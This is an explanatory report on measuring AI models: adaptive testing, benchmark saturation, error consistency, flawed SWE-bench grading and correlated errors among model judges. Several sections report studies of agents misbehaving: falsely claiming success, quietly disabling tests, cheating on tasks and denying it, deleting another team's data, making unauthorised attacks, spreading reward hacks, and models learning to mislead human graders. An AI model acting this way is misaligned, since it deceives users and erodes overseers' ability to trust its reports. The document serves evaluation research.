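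These are good results, but the six models had between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters and were partly trained, so they were far weaker than the models for which saturation is the biggest problem. The benchmarks in the experiment could compare those stronger models only if they contained items that the best models still fail, and several of the benchmarks have few such items left.

ATLAS, a similar method described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), stops when the estimate is precise enough instead of after a fixed number of items. It uses at least 30 items and at most 500. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't rely too much on one type of question. Hofmann and colleagues tried a similar stopping rule on HellaSwag. They needed about 20 items for a model at the beginning of its training and over 80 midway through, so a fixed number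 would have been more than necessary at the beginning or too few for a precise estimate midway through.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

An adaptive test still draws on a limited pool of items. Another approach combines benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model that saturates the easy ones still has room to improve on the hard ones. Combining them is difficult because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. A model from 2022 may have results on MMLU but not on Humanity's Last Exam, and developers may not bother to run a new model on MMLU.

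*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way around this by comparing models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middle one both took an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one both took a hard benchmark. The middle model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so we can compare the old model with the new one. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at once, across a large collection of both. It resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items.

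Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results appear. The researchers found that estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the method didn't use dates. Scores on a saturated benchmark would have flattened over the same period. The straight line is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that AI abilities themselves grow at a constant rate, because the scale's units come from the fitted formula.

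Other researchers have built on the index. *Messier* (2026) takes existing results of AI agents and fits the simplest item response model, in which every item has the same discrimination. Its ranking agrees with Epoch's for the 74 models that appear in both. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch's index to place agents and tasks on one scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the ranking was almost the same as one based on pass rate alone.

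We should expect that last result, because in the simplest item response model, two AI models that take the same items and pass the same number get the same ability estimate, whichever items they passed. A joint scale is therefore valuable when models took different tests, but adds little to a leaderboard where they all took the same one.

*FrontierCS 2* gets extra information in another way, by including in its fit how far each run's score fell below or rose above that of a human reference solution, as well as whether the run passed. If every agent fails a task, pass-or-fail grades can't rank them, but the margins may show that one came much closer than the others. Margins can also help at the top of the scale if the graders can measure how good a correct answer is.

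A single scale also hides differences between models that are good at different things. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI, notes that a specialised model can score low on Epoch's index while excelling in its own field. The index is also purely relative, so it can rank one model above another without showing whether either is good enough for a particular job. When the audit repeated its tests on two other scales, one of its three hypotheses held up on only one of them, so the choice of scale can affect a study's conclusions.

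### When the pool has nothing hard enough

Choosing items well can only bring out information that the pool already contains. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for every item and that a new model passes even the hardest one 99% of the time. The adaptive method will pick the hardest items because they are the most informative, but each provides at most 0.0099 units of information. The evaluator would need about 2,500 items at that level to reach a standard error of 0.2.

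An adaptive test can run into trouble even before a model passes every item. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items none of their 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because no evidence separates them. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items and then has no basis for choosing the next one. They recommend regularly refitting the item difficulties with newer models, which helps as long as those models still fail some items. Once they pass them all, someone has to write harder questions. A joint scale has the same limit, since it extends only as far as the hardest existing benchmark.

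All these methods try to measure ability precisely, which can conflict with finding rare failures. An item that a model passes 99.9% of the time carries about 250 times less information about its ability than one it passes half the time, so an adaptive test avoids it. Yet failing once in a thousand attempts could matter a great deal if the item is a request for medical advice. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive testing to safety benchmarks, where choosing the most informative items means favouring prompts on which a model's behaviour is least predictable. This allows two models' safety to be compared with fewer prompts, but leaves rare failures mostly unexamined.

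The estimates of difficulty also come from earlier models. If those models could all count the letters in "cranberry", an adaptive test would rate the question as easy and rarely give it to a strong model. If the strong model got it wrong on a full test, the mistake would be fitted as chance error and would lower the model's ability score slightly, but the score wouldn't show that the model has a peculiar weakness with letters.

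Evaluators could look for such surprises directly. If the fit gives a model a 99% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, the model should fail about ten. If it fails 30, luck alone doesn't explain the result, and reading the failures may reveal what they have in common. Evaluators would have to run the easy items that adaptive testing skips to save money, and they would find a weakness only if somebody had already written a question that triggers it.

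## How do the errors of stronger models differ from earlier ones?

Beizer's first law predicts that the failures left after years of testing will be subtler than the ones developers have already removed. People often say the same of AI models, but "subtle" can mean several things, and an error can be subtle in one way and blatant in another. Testers can measure at least four properties separately:

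| Property | What to measure | Effect on a test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Share of runs in which the model fails | Lowers $p$, the chance that a test triggers the failure |
| Inconsistent | How often a failed item passes on a rerun | One try per item can miss the failure |
| Dependent on context | Failure rate in long or unusual situations, compared with short and ordinary ones | $p$ is lower in the suite than in real use |
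| Hard to recognise | Share of wrong outputs that graders accept | Lowers $d$, the chance that the grader notices |

### Right on one try, wrong on another

The best evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

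The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that counts the best of four tries, so no family of questions was beyond them. The strict measure counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly on all four tries, 16 correct answers in all. The five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

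A single-try score hides this because it averages over all the answers. Suppose a model gets 97% of its answers right. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. If it got every answer wrong in a few families and every answer right in the rest, it would get all 16 right in 97% of them. The real figure is about 86%, so the errors cluster in certain families, but the model still gets some answers right in those families.

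A rough calculation shows how much one try can miss. A model that is right 97% of the time gives about 65 wrong answers when asked 544 questions four times each. If it makes errors in 14% of families, those 65 errors are spread over about 19 families, an average of three to four wrong answers out of 16 in each. A tester who asked one question from each family once would see about four failures and no sign of trouble in the other 15 or so families. The share of families without errors, here 86%, also depends on the number of tries and would probably be lower with eight tries per question.

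Earlier models were inconsistent too. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. Stronger models are more consistent overall, but almost all of their remaining errors on these questions are ones they sometimes avoid.

These errors are also easy to recognise, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if it was simple, relatable and had "shock value", meaning that a strong model's failure on it would look absurd. Their exam leaves out wrong answers that look right, so it can't show whether those have become more common. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on those questions than on text questions. The 73% depends partly on how many picture questions the exam contains, so it doesn't estimate the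 share of visual errors across everything people ask.

### Do errors become more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether errors become more random or more systematic as models grow and reason for longer. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that the model repeats, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They then calculated what they call error-incoherence:

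$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its errors are inconsistent.

The measure is easiest to understand for coding tasks, where unit tests check the model's work. If the model passes a test in a share $m$ of its runs, its error is $1-m$, its squared bias is $(1-m)^2$ and its variance is $m(1-m)$. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals $m$. Across many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would pass on a rerun.

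This means error-incoherence can rise because a model has improved. Suppose a model fails a test in 27 of 30 runs, and its successor fails the same test in three. The error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. But an improved model can also have an error-incoherence of zero, if it always passes some tests and always fails the others.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, three reasoning models from 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. In one case, chosen because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

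Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The two were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were less consistent. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model is answering. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about how the models work, but it matters less to testers, who have to find inconsistent errors whatever causes them.

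Long tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in one action out of 1,000. A suite of 200 single-action tests has an 18% chance of revealing the problem, but a task of 500 actions will go wrong 39% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figure could be much lower, although Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world often can't be undone.

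The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions from MMLU by difficulty and gave them to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another forum post, points out that the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions.

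Errors in the answer keys may explain the result on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume there are none, but MMLU has some mislabelled questions. A strong model will be marked wrong on those every time, so as its real errors disappear, the mislabelled questions make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

The forum post also objects that the word "incoherence" is misleading, because a model that rarely errs can still score very high. A co-author of the paper agreed in a reply that the term had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. With that narrower meaning, the study is good evidence that failures on long tasks are hard to reproduce, but weak evidence that they become harder to reproduce as models grow. The models it tested are also far behind today's best.

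Inconsistent errors are easier to detect, because testers can run an item twice and see whether the answers disagree. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. Neither method helps with an error that the model repeats every time.

### Wrong answers that look right

Even a frequent and consistent error can go unnoticed if it looks like a correct answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that this was becoming more common. The larger models of that time were more accurate than smaller ones and avoided fewer questions. As a result, according to OODA Loop's *bigger ai chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, when models didn't respond accurately, they increasingly gave a wrong answer rather than avoid the question.

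Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a larger one answers 70 correctly, avoids five and gets 25 wrong. Failures fall from 60 to 30. Avoided questions are easy to notice, but a wrong answer may pass for a right one. If a reader notices every avoided question and half of the wrong answers, $d$, the share of failures noticed, falls from 83% to 58%. The reader overlooks 10 failures by the older model and 12 or 13 by the larger one.

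Zhou and colleagues also studied whether people could spot the mistakes. *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, a short summary of the research, notes that human supervisors frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that supervision by users was not a solution because people rely on the models too much. The team later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the problem was.

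Since then, performance has changed most on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough that the models made no errors. The best models in Humanity's First Exam still make some, but they correctly answer 96% to 98% of questions that Kelly and colleagues had selected because earlier models failed them. The decline in avoidance need not continue, because it came partly from how developers trained the models, and they could train new ones to admit uncertainty more often.

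Models now also carry out long tasks as agents, so a plausible wrong answer can be a false report of success. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then disabled it without saying so. A user who reads only the agent's final message would count these sessions as successes.

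### Progress is uneven

The rate of a given failure varies widely between models, even those released around the same time. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of it, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

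The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference far too large to be chance. A suite of twenty runs would almost certainly catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating at least once, but would have only about a 15% chance of catching Astra. Small differences between the best models mean much less. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1% of runs, and a few runs either way could change which of the two OpenAI models had the lower rate.

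Models may still cheat elsewhere despite low rates on this benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The headline is consistent with Gray Swan's results, because a model that cheats only once in 1,000 runs has still cheated.

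Newer models can also get worse in one respect while they improve in others. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. Developers could have missed this change if they had dropped a test for such behaviour because earlier models seldom failed it.

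### Failures that appear only in teams

People now use teams of AI agents for some jobs, and a team can fail in ways that no test of a single agent could reveal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one agent and, separately, a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents ran on the same model. The researchers then tested the programs on 100 patient records, 28 of which were sepsis cases.

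The program had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for the older Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

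A second job gave a different result, so the first does not show that stronger models make worse teams in general. The agents had to build a news recommender that attracted many views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator could not have predicted either result from how each model behaved alone.

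To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis teams, one agent divided the work among eight others, and each tended to stay within its own part. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. They explained much less of the gap in the recommender task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

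If an agent does its own part correctly, testing it may reveal no fault, because the failure lies in how the team divides responsibility. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably fixed the problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification.

The study has limits. All five models were from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost that many real jobs don't have. A team that chose to save money also wasn't disobeying its instructions. It did worse compared with what the same model chose when working alone, which is a sensible standard but not the only one.

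Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model's low cheating rate when working alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once another agent in its group has cheated.

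### Obvious errors that nobody tested for

Some errors that strong models still make are not subtle in any of the four ways. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best, answering nine correctly (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% right, although it did very well on reasoning and coding benchmarks. Three people who tried the same puzzles averaged 96.1%.

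The experiment was small, with three people and five puzzles of each kind, but the gap is far too wide for the sample size to explain. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But these failures were frequent, occurred on short, simple questions, and could be recognised by anyone looking at the picture. A test suite could miss them simply because it included no puzzles of this kind.

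Strong models score about 10% on one exam of easy questions and 97% on another, partly because of newer models and partly because of how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues accepted a question if at least one of five models, including smaller, cheaper ones, failed it at least once in four tries. A question that each model would fail only 5% of the time had a 64% chance of qualifying in those 20 tries, so the exam can contain many questions that the best models nearly always get right.

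User reports also show that obvious errors persist. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 reports of destructive actions. The project rates 121 of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. More importantly, people can report only the errors they notice, so we can't tell from the collection what share of all errors is obvious.

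An AI grader won't necessarily fill these gaps, because it may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, tended to do badly on the same psychology experiments in *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people.

The claim that the remaining errors are subtler is therefore most convincing for the kinds of tasks developers already test. On those tasks, the best models' failures are often rare and inconsistent, so repeating each item many times will reveal more of them. But repeating an old suite can't reveal a weakness that none of its items touch. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, all six models failed all five puzzles that required counting tangled loops, while the three people got every one right. One such puzzle in a suite would have exposed the problem on the first try.

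## Why do graders accept wrong answers?

Even with better test items, when a grader accepts a model's wrong answer, the suite records a pass and probably nobody will look at that answer again.

Graders also reject right answers. This lowers the model's score and produces false alarms that someone has to separate from the real failures, but it doesn't hide a failure. Researchers tend to find wrongly accepted answers when they recheck passes, and wrongly rejected ones when they recheck failures.

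### Tests that check too little

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a problem that somebody reported and a developer later fixed. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs the test files that the developer changed when making the original fix, and counts the task as solved if the tests pass. Most people use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for quality.

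The projects have many other tests that the benchmark doesn't run. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of them on 877 passing patches from three AI tools and found that 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the developer's own fix passed. One of these patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data in an older format. It failed one of the other tests, apparently because Django's existing decoder couldn't read the result.

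Even a project's full set of tests misses some wrong patches. In SymPy, a program for algebra, creating an ordinary point sometimes caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". One AI tool stopped the error by switching off the check in that situation. SymPy would then also accept points with imaginary coordinates, and no existing test covered that case.

Wang and colleagues found this patch by having a language model write new tests that would give different results for the AI's patch and the developer's. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches and checked 77 of those patches by hand. They found that 22 were wrong and four were right, but couldn't judge the other 51 because the original report didn't specify which behaviour the developers wanted.

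From this sample they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points. They counted every undecided patch as right. If all of those were wrong, the share would be about 31%, so 11% is better read as a low estimate than a best guess.

The lenient grading may also have distorted the ranking. One tool led another by 7.2 points, but it also produced more patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix. Without those patches, the lead would be 2.2 points. Discarding them all is too strict, since some were fine, but the drop shows that a lead of several points could be largely due to lenient grading.

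### Tests that demand too much

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were really the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

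In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't include that name. A model that fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One developer had fixed three problems with a SymPy function at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

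OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Models can sometimes pass such tasks, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen details of the original changes in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

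OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months, after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

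If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, since only 70% of the tasks are sound. It may have guessed or remembered what would pass the tests, or written incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers named weak tests more often than any other problem, while the AI agents blamed weak tests in only 4.1%.

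Both benchmarks use tests that were each written by developers to check one particular change. Those tests didn't need to accept every other correct solution or reject every incorrect one.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A project might not want a patch even if it passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

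The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Not all of those patches were wrong. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, some because they broke other parts of the program, and some because they didn't solve the problem. The models also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human developer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing as models improved, but the trend was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their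 release.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch in one of the 27 tasks. This rate looks much lower than the one in OpenAI's audit, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI had also chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are most likely to be the reason for such failures.

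Some benchmarks now try to grade as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the coding company Cognition. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and set requirements that a patch must meet to score anything. The maintainer checks for requirements that are too loose by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, and for ones that are too strict by writing a correct solution that differs from the reference. A language model also adapts the tests to details such as the function names in each patch, so a correct fix shouldn't fail just because it has no function named `get_annotation`.

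This standard rejects some patches that work. In one task, models had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer counted this as a failure, which is reasonable for code that people have to maintain. But it's a different kind of failure from a program that gives wrong results.

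Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) extended the benchmark to larger tasks with stricter requirements. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention. Cognition also checked the developers' original fixes and ended up with a different reference solution in 80% of the tasks. One original fix contained a security vulnerability, so a benchmark that treated that fix as the right answer would have given full marks to a patch with the same vulnerability.

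Cognition says the first version made 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. That figure is hard to interpret because the announcement uses it both for wrongly accepted solutions and for all grading errors, and because the company was assessing its own product. The method is still a clear improvement on reusing a developer's tests, though it takes 40 hours per task.

Having AI agents write the tests would be cheaper, but they make both kinds of mistake. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TestPrism*, had agents write tests for 300 programming tasks, then ran the tests on five right and five wrong solutions to each. These are the results for three of the models:

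| Model that wrote the tests | Right alternatives accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Tasks with every solution judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.7% | 79.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 86.0% | 23.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 50.3% | 86.3% | 11.3% |

GLM 5.3 wrote the tests that caught the most wrong solutions, but they also rejected half of the right ones. A simpler and common check is whether tests fail on the original program and pass on one reference solution. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests that met this standard in 59.7% of tasks, but more than half of those successes no longer counted once Li and colleagues ran the tests on the other solutions. Some of their labels could be wrong, because they called a solution right if it passed the tests of the benchmark it came from, and those benchmarks included some from the SWE-bench family. Two experts had reviewed the benchmark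 tests first, which should have removed some of the faulty ones.

### How reliable are human graders?

People can notice problems that no test covers, but they are inconsistent and have limited time. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, even though their own projects had previously accepted them. Some of this disagreement may be because they were reviewing old code without their usual automated checks. Careful screening by several people can also miss problems. Three experts reviewed every task considered for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 flawed ones still got through.

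Training a model on people's approval may also make its wrong answers harder for them to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge short programs or answers to reading questions. After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

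Those models were far weaker than today's, and people with more time would have caught more of the mistakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the cause does. If graders regularly miss some kind of mistake, training on their approval does nothing to discourage it and may reward it. The training lowers the power formula's $d$, the chance that the grader notices a failure, without necessarily making failures rarer.

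### Can AI models check each other?

One remedy is to have a model help with the checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone.

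Many evaluations now use a model, which researchers call a judge, to grade answers. This works badly if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. A judge that would make a false statement itself will probably accept that statement in another model's answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

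$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected agreement between two unrelated models that have the same accuracy and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. $\kappa_p$ is 0 if the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and 1 if they always choose the same option. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time. If the two models agree 90% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.46.

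Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge overrated both a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model, and ranked them in the wrong order. It judged the smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

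They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer made especially similar errors.

More recent judges show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among five weaker models, the correlation was 0.20.

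This makes a panel of judges less useful than it looks. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, the three strong judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Three independent judges who were each right 92% of the time would be right about 98% of the time by majority vote, but the majority vote of these three was right only 93.3% of the time. Adding weaker judges with different errors doesn't necessarily help. On the same dataset, a panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker models made so many mistakes.

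Suppose a model and a judge would each get 5% of the questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the judge shares 5% of the model's errors. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it shares about 58%. If the judge accepts every error it shares and catches the rest, $d$ falls from 95% to about 42%.

The calculation assumes that the judge relies only on its own beliefs, as Goel and colleagues' judges did. Real graders often have other evidence, such as a reference answer or the result of running the code, and may use it to catch mistakes they would have made themselves. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Still, using a different kind of system as the judge does not guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised judge called Jev, and the language models also made nearly all of Jev's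 confident errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these studies count errors by comparing models with an answer key or with human labels, which contain errors too. A few of them hardly matter while models are weak. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and that a model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Model's true accuracy | Real failures | Right answers marked wrong | Share of recorded failures caused by the key |
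|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 7% |
| 98% | 20 | about 20 | about half |
| 99.8% | 2 | about 20 | 91% |

The answer key is equally bad in all three cases. But for the best model, on average only one in 11 recorded failures is real, so someone reading through them may reasonably stop. The recorded score also can't rise much above 98%, however good the model becomes.

Small benchmarks of very hard questions are especially vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because the people who write the answers can make mistakes. On a benchmark of 50 questions, one wrong answer in the key would lower a perfect model's score by two percentage points.

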